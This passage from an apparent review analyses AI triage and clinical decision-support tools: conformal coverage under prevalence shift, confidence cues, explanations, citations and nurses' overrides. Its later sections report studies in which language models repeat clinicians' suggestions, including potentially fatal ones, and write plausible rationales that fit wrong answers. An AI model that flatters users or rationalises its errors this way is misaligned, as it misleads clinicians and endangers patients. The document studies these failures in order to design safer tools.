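An error rate that holds on average can hide a very high rate among the sickest patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how much room the guarantee leaves. In their data, 22.8% of patients had the bad outcome. Out of 1,000 patients, 228 would have it, and a 10% error rate permits 100 misses. If all the misses fell on those 228, only 128 of them (56.1%) would be covered. In general the floor is

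coverage of sick patients ≥ 1 − *α*/*π*

where *π* is the share of patients who are sick, and the floor is zero if *α* is larger than *π*. In an emergency department where 5% of patients needed immediate care, a tool could miss every one of them and still keep a promise of 90% coverage.

Li and colleagues tested triage software on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The software released a patient without review if its prediction set for that patient contained only survival, and sent everyone else to a clinician. "Triage" here means deciding which patients need human review, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't apply directly to emergency departments.

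The team had trained the models on a different group of patients with a higher death rate. When they applied one model unchanged, it released nobody. They then adjusted its risk estimates to match the death rate in a pilot sample of 31 patients, set the cut-off on another 31, and tested the result on the remaining 61. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

| | Sent to review | Patients who died, released without review | Overall coverage |
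| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Adjusted to the new death rate | 42.5% | 39.0% | 91.0% |
| Adjusted, separate cut-off for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | |

After the adjustment, almost all of the 9% of errors were in patients who died. The cut-off came mostly from survivors, who were the large majority, so it fitted them well. A hospital that looked only at workload and overall coverage would have thought the adjustment a success, because review fell by more than half and coverage stayed above 90%.

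Using one cut-off for everyone was enough to produce the problem, even without the adjustment. A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the adjustment was applied.

Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome largely solved the problem, but did so by sending nearly everyone to review. At a 10% error rate, this method needs at least nine patients with the bad outcome to set a usable cut-off, and the samples of 31 patients contained only about seven on average. When the team used 61 patients, about 14 of whom had died, the method still sent 85% to review.

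All these percentages are rough. A typical test group contained about 14 deaths, so 39% is five or six people, and the figure varied widely between splits. The shortage of cases may be less serious in emergency care. If one visit in 200 involves a patient who truly belongs at level 1, a department would see nine such patients in about 1,800 visits. A large department could reach that total within weeks, but it would still have to establish which patients truly belonged at level 1.

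The mix of patients in emergency departments changes, for example in a bad influenza season or after a nearby clinic closes. A cut-off set on last summer's records may not give the promised error rate in January. Qiang and colleagues have not tested CRS-Triage under such a change either, because they drew their training and test patients from the same dataset each time. A model may also fail to detect that a patient is unlike those in its training data. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that such patients could receive the same numeric confidence score as a textbook case.

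### Asking a second model

A hospital can also run the case through a second model and warn the physician when the two disagree. This helps less the more often both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each assign the wrong triage level to 100 of 1,000 patients. For simplicity, assume that when both are wrong about a patient, they assign the same wrong level. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 10 patients. If they were trained on similar data, both might be wrong about 70.

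| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models disagree | 180 patients | 60 patients |
| First model wrong when they disagree | 90 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| Models agree | 820 patients | 940 patients |
| Both wrong when they agree | 10 (1.2%) | 70 (7.4%) |

In both columns, the first model has a 50% chance of being wrong when the two models disagree. When they agree, that chance drops from 10% to about 1% if their errors are independent, but is still above 7% if they share errors. The physician cannot tell from the screen which situation she is in.

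Different language models sometimes make the same error. HLTH (2026), a health-industry site, describes a September 2025 test in which every model blamed a patient's cough on enalapril, a blood pressure drug that often causes coughing, even though the patient started taking it after the cough began. This is one anecdote about models that are now a year old, but the triage tests contain similar cases. For example, at least seven of 15 chatbots under-triaged a patient with severe panic disorder. A physician who consulted two of those seven would have found them in agreement.

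Giving the two models different information should help. CRS-Triage does something similar by comparing a prediction from the vital signs with one from the complaint, since a mistyped pulse affects only the first. Without the disagreement measure, the average penalty at 80% coverage rose from 0.208 to 0.231. Two chatbots that read the same typed summary lack this protection, because a mistake in the summary misleads both.

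A physician can treat a warning flag as a reason to look at the case again, but if a second model writes out an opinion, she has to judge another fluent text. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions for physicians, warns that a plausible second opinion may move a doctor's decision in the wrong direction.

### The traffic-light trial

One randomised trial has tested a warning of this kind on physicians. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. All the physicians had some training in using language models.

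Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was the same for every case. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, the three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also produced the original advice.

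The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points. The gain is about half that size, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, so the comparison does not show that the lights undo half of the harm.

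The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the physicians got better at spotting wrong advice. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and the abstract doesn't give separate results for wrong and right recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, it was about 15 points on those cases. Physicians might also have improved on the other three, for instance because a high rating made them more confident in following good advice. A large gain on wrong advice could also hide a small loss on right advice. The registration lists an analysis by colour among its aims, which would help, but comparing results for right and wrong advice would answer the question directly.

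The scoring makes the average even harder to interpret. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists 18 points for the best final diagnosis and 1 point for each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding. A few physicians who changed their final diagnosis could therefore have produced much of the difference.

It is also impossible to separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group received both. That would take four groups: neither cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both. The accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, but it could have raised the average by making physicians more sceptical of all of them. General scepticism can easily help when half of the recommendations are wrong. When only one in ten is wrong, physicians have to be far more selective in their overrides to do any good.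 The cues might therefore do harm in a hospital even if they helped in the trial.

A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would also be useful. If its scores rose too, the benefit would come from the lights prompting physicians to slow down, whatever their colour.

The planted errors may have been easier for the light to catch than real ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and the three models then rated the altered version, so GPT-5.1 could flag a mistake it would never have made. In a real department it would be rating its own mistakes, and the same reasoning that produced them could lead it to rate them favorably.

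Averaging can also hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% average 83%, so the light is orange although one rating indicates serious doubt. Three ratings of 95% would also produce orange. If language models rarely give ratings of 100%, most good advice will be orange too, and the colour will do little to distinguish it from bad advice.

### False reassurance, false alarms and deferred patients

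A green light can lead a physician to skip a check she would otherwise have made. Qazi and colleagues kept a standard safety warning on the green recommendations to prevent this, but the warning does not show which of them are wrong. The danger is greatest when the models share an error, because the wrong recommendation can then get a green light.

Accepting an unflagged recommendation can still be reasonable. In MIMIC-IV-ED, CRS-Triage under-triaged 4.7% of the patients it did not defer, well below the 9% threshold for raising a level when under-triage is ten times as bad as over-triage. At that ratio, the physician can accept these levels unless she sees something worrying. At twenty to one, the average patient's risk is almost at the threshold. The developers trained the model at three to one, so a hospital that weighs the harms differently would need to retrain it or choose another threshold.

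False alarms become more common as the tool improves. The warning in the earlier example flagged 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, so it raises more false alarms when more of the recommendations are right.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Warnings per 1,000 patients | Warnings that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 115 | 61% |
| 2% | 63 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 53 | 7% |

The warning separates correct advice from incorrect advice equally well in every row. But with the best tool, a physician who investigates each warning finds no error in about 14 of every 15 cases, and she may start to dismiss the warnings. Hospitals can show fewer warnings by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more errors.

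There is little direct evidence on how quickly physicians tire of triage warnings. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post, describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on. This finding is about tool use rather than responses to warnings, but it matters for the design of both. In the traffic-light trial, the colours appeared only when a physician opened the panel with ChatGPT's advice. If the triage level is already in the record but the warning appears only after a click, a tired physician may see the level without ever seeing the warning.

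Deferral avoids this problem, since there is no recommendation to accept. The study of acute respiratory failure described earlier found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall. Physicians may still draw conclusions from a deferral. OpenEvidence refused only in cases that were not urgent, so a physician used to it might take a deferral as a sign that the patient is not very ill. In CRS-Triage, a deferral can just as well mean that nobody has taken the blood pressure of a patient who is bleeding, so the screen should give the reason for the deferral.

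The work that deferral adds depends on how the hospital staffs triage. At 80% coverage, the tool would defer 40 patients a day in a department with 200 daily arrivals. If a nurse still assesses everyone, these 40 need no more work than they did before the tool. If the hospital has cut triage staff or sends deferred patients to a physician, 40 extra assessments of five minutes each would take more than three hours a day.

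Claims of very safe automation often depend on extensive human review. Saka reports that a tuned version of the legal system caught 96.3% of the errors it would have made and was 96.8% accurate on the cases it decided alone. Those it decided alone and got wrong made up 0.5% of all cases, so it decided only about 16% alone and sent the other 84% to a lawyer. The safest method in the lung cancer audit sent an even larger share to review.

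Deferrals would probably also rise when staff are busiest. Busy nurses leave more fields empty, which lowers CRS-Triage's reliability score. When the team hid half of the recorded values, the average score for the record dropped to about 0.68 of its normal level. With a fixed threshold, lower scores would send more patients back to staff who were already too busy to take their measurements.

A deferred patient also needs a place in the queue while waiting for someone to decide. In MIMIC-IV-ED, CRS-Triage would have under-triaged about 29% of the patients it deferred if it had given them a level. That is high enough to justify placing every deferred patient one level above the model's best guess until a clinician has seen them, even if under-triage is only three times as bad as over-triage. But a crowded department with 40 such patients a day might have nowhere to put them.

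## Explanations, citations and the order in which advice is shown

A physician can learn from a confidence score that a recommendation is doubtful, but not why. An explanation could show her the reason, such as a reading that does not fit the triage level. But an explanation can signal an error only if it looks worse to her for wrong advice than for correct advice.

Suppose the tool places the woman with abdominal pain at level 3, with the explanation that she is young, alert and likely to need blood tests and a scan. All of this is true, but it would also be true of a patient who belonged at level 3, so it doesn't help the physician detect the error. A note that the record contains no pregnancy test would be more useful, provided that such notes appeared more often with wrong levels than with right ones.

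### Explanations written to fit the answer

Many explanations start from the answer and work backwards. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had one program classify photographs of skin and a language model then write reasons for the classification. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real sign of melanoma but also occurs in some harmless moles. The language model rarely invented signs. More often it cited genuine criteria that the mole met only in part, which is harder for a reader to notice.

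In a randomised experiment with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. According to *AI Consilium*, the advice lowered diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Chanda and colleagues describe a study in which heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, made radiologists quicker to defer to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong. They also cite an experiment in which citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random and so gave no evidence that the answers were right.

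Other results are more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations based on the features dermatologists look for. These raised doctors' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, however, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The average does not show whether they rejected more wrong advice, which would mean the explanations exposed errors, or only accepted more right advice.

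### Citations in the CORA study

Citations look more promising, because a physician can compare the source with the answer. Chanda and colleagues tested this in a dermatology experiment with a system called CORA. It searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and searches up to twice more if it classifies them as insufficient. A language model then answers the question and lists the passages it used.

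The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, marked whether each of its passages supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The citations gave physicians some indication of whether CORA was right. The published figures imply that physicians found no supporting passage in 46 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (50%) and in about 122 of the 644 where it was right (19%). CORA was therefore wrong in about 27% of the decisions where physicians found no support and 8% of those where they found some, compared with 12.5% overall. The signal was weak because half of the wrong answers came with a passage that seemed to support them.

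The next table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Its two columns show the measures called RAIR and RSR in earlier sections.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

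Chanda and colleagues call the result in the right-hand column a safety risk. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right one 15 times out of 23 and kept it the other 8 times (34.8%). The groups are so small that one decision changes a percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is 17% to 53%, and the interval for the 92.0% starts at 79%, so the 57-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could be much smaller.

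The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because physicians who saw no supporting passage rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. In those 75 decisions, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians' final answers were right 40 times, ten fewer than if they had accepted all of CORA's advice. When a passage did seem supportive, physicians barely distinguished good advice from bad, switching to right advice 77% of the time and abandoning a right answer 65% of the time.

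It's not clear how much of this the citations caused, because the physicians judged the support themselves and it wasn't randomly assigned. A physician's knowledge of the subject might have led her both to see that a passage proved nothing and to keep her answer. One who already found CORA's answer convincing might have read the passage generously, despite the instruction to judge support separately from correctness. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle this, pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, only match the topic or contradict them, and with no passages. Their study had no group without citations and no group that only took a second look, so it can't show what produced the rise in accuracy either.

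The conditions were easier than at a triage desk. The researchers used only questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient, about 45% of the original set. They left out any with more than five cited passages and highlighted the relevant sentences. Even so, they expected a session to last 20 to 30 minutes, or roughly 75 to 110 seconds per question. Reading passages at that pace would take up much of a triage encounter that lasts a few minutes.

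Citing a guideline might not help much either. A passage saying that stable patients with abdominal pain belong at level 3 if they need blood tests and a scan would appear to support level 3 for the woman, but it would not establish that she is stable, which is the fact in doubt.

### Why another study found physicians resilient

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Xu and colleagues that reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia, DBMI, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while lay people's accuracy fell.

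The preprint by Xu and colleagues describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people sorted photographs into melanomas and harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of various skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Every participant saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms: with a confidence figure only, with a heat map, with similar images, or with a written explanation from a language model.

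When the AI was right, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points, while the prediction and confidence figure alone raised it by 8.6. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, and the prediction and confidence figure alone lowered it by 14.6. Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever form of advice they saw.

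The physicians had very little accuracy to lose, however. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases.

| | CORA physicians | Primary care physicians | Lay people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Open diagnosis from a photograph | Melanoma or harmless mole |
| Right without AI | 70.8% | 11.5% | 69.7% |
| AI right | 87.5% | about 79% | 83.3% |
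| Change in accuracy when AI was wrong | −18 points | about 0 | −21 points with written explanations |

When CORA was wrong, physicians lost 35% of their right answers. If the primary care physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen only from 11.5% to about 7.5%. Each of the four explanation groups made roughly 95 decisions with wrong advice, and would have started with about 11 right answers and lost about four. A loss that small could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

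Xu reads this differently in Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. He argues that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. The experiment does not establish this, because a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scored the same as one who ignored the AI and kept hers.

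A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps, since a larger share of the students were "deferential". But Xu and colleagues applied that label to anyone who got no right answers on the cases the AI got wrong. A physician who could not diagnose any of those photographs would be labelled deferential even if they had never followed the AI.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations did little measurable harm to physicians on a task they could rarely do alone, but physicians who often know the answer can be persuaded to abandon it. Triage is more like the CORA task in this respect, because nurses in the Californian study assigned about two-thirds of levels correctly and so had many correct answers that they could be persuaded to change.

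Zewe also reports that clinicians did best when shown a prediction without an explanation. The advantage over written explanations was 8.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 20.7-point advantage to a 4.4-point disadvantage. A triage level alone is also the quickest to read, and this study provides no evidence that adding a written explanation would make physicians more accurate.

### Recording the physician's judgement first

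A physician's disagreement with the tool is a sign that its advice may be wrong, but if she sees the tool's triage level before she has assessed the patient, she may never form a different opinion. A judgement-first design asks her to enter her own level before the software shows its level. This also gives the hospital the initial answers it needs to measure how often physicians abandon a correct level after seeing the advice.

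Xu and colleagues tested the order of advice in both experiments. Half of the participants decided alone and then saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. The physicians' final accuracy differed by 2 points between the two orders, which could easily be chance. More of them were "deferential" when the AI came first. The largest increase was 19 points, among those who saw written explanations, but with 153 physicians in eight groups, that is about four people.

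A trial published in 2026 compared the two orders more directly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using ordinary resources such as Google, and revised them after seeing the AI's.

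| | AI first | Physician first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The 3-point difference in total score could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

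The trial provides little evidence about which order helps physicians catch mistakes, although its result seems to favor showing the advice first. The AI averaged 87% alone on these cases, and nobody planted errors in its advice. When advice is this much better than physicians' own answers, they will tend to score higher with whichever order makes them follow it more closely.

Physicians who write down an answer before seeing the AI's advice may still change it. In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physicians consulted the AI, although they rose in 52. Every physician in the CORA study also answered first, yet they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

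The physician-first order took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. It took 92 seconds longer after Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. These increases of 9 to 15% would add about 27 to 44 seconds to a five-minute triage encounter, or 1.5 to 2.4 hours a day in a department with 200 arrivals.

Entering a triage level before seeing the software's might take much less time than the task in the trial, because it takes one click and the physicians in the trial had to write out diagnoses with evidence for and against each. It would take much more time if a physician had to examine patients earlier than she otherwise would. The quickest approach would probably be to have the triage nurse, who assesses the patient anyway, enter a level before the software shows its own. If the record kept both levels, the physician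 could see at a glance whether they differed.

### When the software sees the physician's answer

A judgement-first design can go wrong if the AI reads the physician's judgement before making its own. The physicians in the trial pasted their answers into the same conversation as the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) say in the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, that they had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not.

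When the software's advice partly repeats a physician's own answer, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is correct. A physician who assigns triage level 3 and then sees the software do the same may still feel reassured.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a simulated clinician's notes affected the advice of eight language models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

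Two remedies worked in the simulations. One was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the answers, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5% across the models. The other was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. These tests included no physicians, so they do not show whether either remedy would improve decisions.

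A simpler option is for triage software to calculate its level before the clinician enters theirs and show it only afterwards. A structured model that does not take the clinician's level as an input cannot be influenced by it. A language model that reads the triage note might still be influenced by the clinician's opinion, for example if a nurse has typed "probably gastritis".

### Missing inputs, contrary findings and the nearest level

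A display could also show the physician where to look for an error. Some tested displays come close to this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the software produced a table of possible diagnoses that marked who had proposed each one and listed the evidence for and against it. Both groups had access to the table, so the trial could not measure its effect. The software also failed to display the table in 10% of the physician-first cases.

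Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested an interactive display with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The display charted the patient's risk over time and let clinicians open the data behind each risk factor. Clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident with the display, but they were only about as accurate as without it, so the added confidence is not obviously an improvement. Senior clinicians checked the data more actively and took slightly longer. The patients were long-term and had many recorded visits, whereas a triage nurse may have only one set of vital signs.

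Other designs are still proposals. Chanda and colleagues suggest warning the physician when a search found little, marking whether a source proves the answer or only shares its topic, and requiring an explicit check before she changes her answer. Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Showing them only on disagreement would save time at triage, but the physician would not see them when she and the tool made the same mistake.

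For triage, the most useful display might be a short list of the missing inputs that could change the level. The software could find them by trying plausible values in each empty field. If nobody had counted the woman's breathing, the screen might read "3 (respiratory rate missing; above 20 would suggest 2)", and the nurse could then count it. A list of every empty field would appear beside nearly every level, right or wrong, so physicians would soon learn to ignore it.

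How well a list of missing information would work depends on the tool. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies only when the prompt left out measurements, so a note that they were missing would have been a good signal. The same note would have been less useful with ChatGPT Health, which missed about as many emergencies with measurements as without. Software also can't list missing information that its records have no field for, such as the date of the woman's last period.

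Findings that count against the recommendation are harder to select. A language model asked for reasons to doubt a triage level can probably find some even when the level is correct, so its reasons would be of little help to the physician. A fixed rule, such as the ESI's limits for vital signs, would be more selective. If the screen showed "heart rate 120" beside the woman's level 3, the physician could check the heart rate in seconds.

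Every triage level has a neighbour, so showing the nearest alternative, as in "3, possibly 2", is informative only if it is limited to cases where the two levels were close.

No published trial appears to have tested any of these three displays on physicians making triage decisions. In a simple test, researchers could give physicians the same patients with right and wrong triage levels, with and without the extra line, and count how many right and wrong levels they override. If the line took five seconds to read, it would add only about 17 minutes of reading a day in a department with 200 daily arrivals.

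## Overrides and error reports in working emergency departments

Hospitals already use AI triage tools on patients, and their records show how often staff reject the advice. The records rarely show whether staff were right to reject it, and they show even less about the advice staff accepted.

### Before and after TriageGO

The tool that Levin and colleagues describe is sold as TriageGO. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues studied its use in three American departments and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Several of the people involved have a financial interest in it. Taylor and his co-author Hinson also helped write the paper by Levin and colleagues. According to that paper's disclosures, Hinson works for a subsidiary of Danaher and is entitled to royalties from the tool. Another Danaher subsidiary sells it, and a third funds some of Taylor's research.

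The departments began using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each start with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Placed at levels 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Placed at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Placed at levels 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients identified at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |

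The share of critical-care patients whom triage failed to identify fell from 21.2% to 16.9%. Nurses also placed a smaller share of all patients in levels 1 and 2 than before, so the improvement did not come from assigning those levels more freely. They seem to have become better at telling the sickest patients from the rest.

The patients may have changed too. The number at levels 1 and 2 barely changed (22,769 before, 22,721 after), while total visits rose by 7,840. If the extra patients were mostly mild cases, the share at the top levels would have fallen without any change in the nurses' judgement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number at level 3 fell by about 4,500. Comparing 180 days with the next 180 also compares different halves of the year, and the first department's "before" period included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Staggering the start dates only partly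 solves this problem.

The study also compared nurses who usually agreed with the tool with those who often did not. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted press article, quotes the result that the high-agreement group generally did better than the AI alone and the low-agreement group always did worse. On the measures where the high-agreement group did better, its few overrides must have corrected more errors than they added. The low-agreement group would have done better by accepting all of the tool's advice.

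More accurate nurses would agree with the tool more often even if they never looked at it, so this pattern does not show that agreeing with the tool makes nurses better. If the tool is right for 90% of patients, a nurse who is right for 95% on her own will agree with it at least 85% of the time, while one who is right for 60% can agree with it at most 70% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support tool).

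### Rejecting good advice

The low-agreement nurses illustrate under-reliance, the rejection of right advice, which also cost the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment some correct answers.

The value of a clinician's disagreement with the software depends on what information she has that it lacks. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in six New York emergency departments of the Mount Sinai health system. At the end of each triage, the nurse predicted, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit the patient. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions, from 574 nurses, with those of a model trained on earlier visits.

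The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 86.7%. Combining the two gave 86.2%, slightly worse than the model alone. Over 46,912 visits, that half-point means the nurses' votes spoiled about 235 more predictions than they corrected. (These accuracy figures flatter everyone. Working back from the published results, the hospitals admitted about one patient in five, so a rule that always predicted "no" would have been right about 80% of the time.)

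Nover and colleagues go too far in concluding that the nurses' predictions added no value to the model's, partly because the model already contained much of the nurses' judgement. Its inputs included the text of the nurse's triage note and the triage level she had assigned, which was one of the strongest single predictors. The experiment therefore tested whether a nurse's yes-or-no prediction adds anything once the model has her triage level and notes.

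The researchers also combined them crudely, counting the nurse's answer as a vote and predicting admission when more than half of the votes favoured it. A guess counted as much as an answer the nurse was certain of. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident that a patient needed admission. Cameron and colleagues suggested letting nurses overrule the tool in those cases. A yes-or-no answer can't support that rule because it doesn't record how confident the nurse is. Adding a "not sure" option would take almost no effort.

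The nurses in this study were not accepting or rejecting advice, so it is not evidence about distrust itself. In a working department, distrust is hard to tell from knowledge of the patient, because both appear in the record as an override. A nurse who raises a patient's level because she dislikes software makes the same entry as one who raises it because the patient is grey and sweating.

Staff can also stop distrusting a tool for poor reasons. UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, introduced a triage tool called KATE in 2023, and experienced nurses worried about its errors and their own liability. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes a case in which a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. Ken Shanahan, a senior manager, said the staff were "definitely sold at that point".

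The seizure was only one case, so to know whether KATE deserved more trust, the nurses would also have needed to count the patients for whom it suggested a higher level and nothing happened, and those for whom it should have suggested one but didn't. People have no reason to remember those patients the way they remember the seizure.

### How free staff are to refuse

In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Brooks quotes Hinson as saying that most hospitals using TriageGO let nurses move one level up or down from its recommendation, "but not further away".

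If nurses can change the tool's triage level by only one, a nurse who thinks a woman with abdominal pain belongs at level 2 can enter only level 3 when the tool assigned level 4. This limit may prevent some careless entries, but it restricts nurses most when the tool's errors are largest. The log would also understate the disagreement, showing a one-level change when the nurse wanted two. A department that keeps the limit could at least let nurses record their preferred level and call a physician.

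KATE, by contrast, alerts the nurse if another triage level may fit better, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*. To refuse the advice, the nurse only has to dismiss the alert and leave the level unchanged. The risk is that a nurse may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that her level is right.

Overriding a recommendation usually takes more effort than accepting it. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a design for a triage system in which nurses must give a rationale only when they disagree with the recommendation. If writing a reason took 20 seconds and nurses overrode 8% of recommendations, a department with 200 daily arrivals would spend about five minutes a day on it. That is trivial for the department, but for a nurse with ten people waiting,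 the extra 20 seconds is still a small penalty for disagreeing.

Recorded reasons are useful and worth keeping. A short list that the nurse can tap ("looks ill", "wrong entry", "history not in record") would make them quicker to give. Asking for a reason after a random one in twenty acceptances would make the effort of overriding and accepting more even, and would help the department learn why people agree with the advice.

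The risk of blame burdens nurses more than the seconds an override takes. UMass Memorial's leaders worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee to assure nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE (TechTarget). This promise is sensible and addresses the fear that made some nurses in the Shanghai survey less favourable to their tool. But nurses also need protection when they accept the tool's advice. If a nurse accepts a wrong triage level and the patient is harmed, the decision is still in her name, and she may have to answer for it if the hospital protects her only when she overrides. The hospital's promise also does not bind a court.

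Many nurses say they do not even have formal permission to override AI. Healthcare Brew reports that in a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, an American union, 29% said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement. The union campaigns for contract terms on AI and the question was not specific to triage, so the figure is a poor estimate for emergency departments. It still suggests that hospitals should ask their staff before assuming they all feel free to disagree.

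Financial incentives can have the same effect. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three TriageGO departments gained $12.6 million in operating margin over the 180 days after introduction, assuming that 70% of their costs were fixed. The gain came from seeing more patients, partly by sending more of them to the fast-track areas for levels 4 and 5. Every upward override works against that. A nurse who notices that her department is proud of its shorter waits may override less without being told to.

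A department could test for this pressure with data it already has. If nurses override the tool much less often when the waiting room is full, while the patients and the tool stay much the same, they are probably accepting advice they would have questioned on a quieter shift.

### What an override rate leaves out

Two large studies report how often nurses changed triage levels proposed by a computer. Both systems applied a written triage scale and were not AI tools, but as with an AI tool, the nurse had to either accept the proposed level or replace it.

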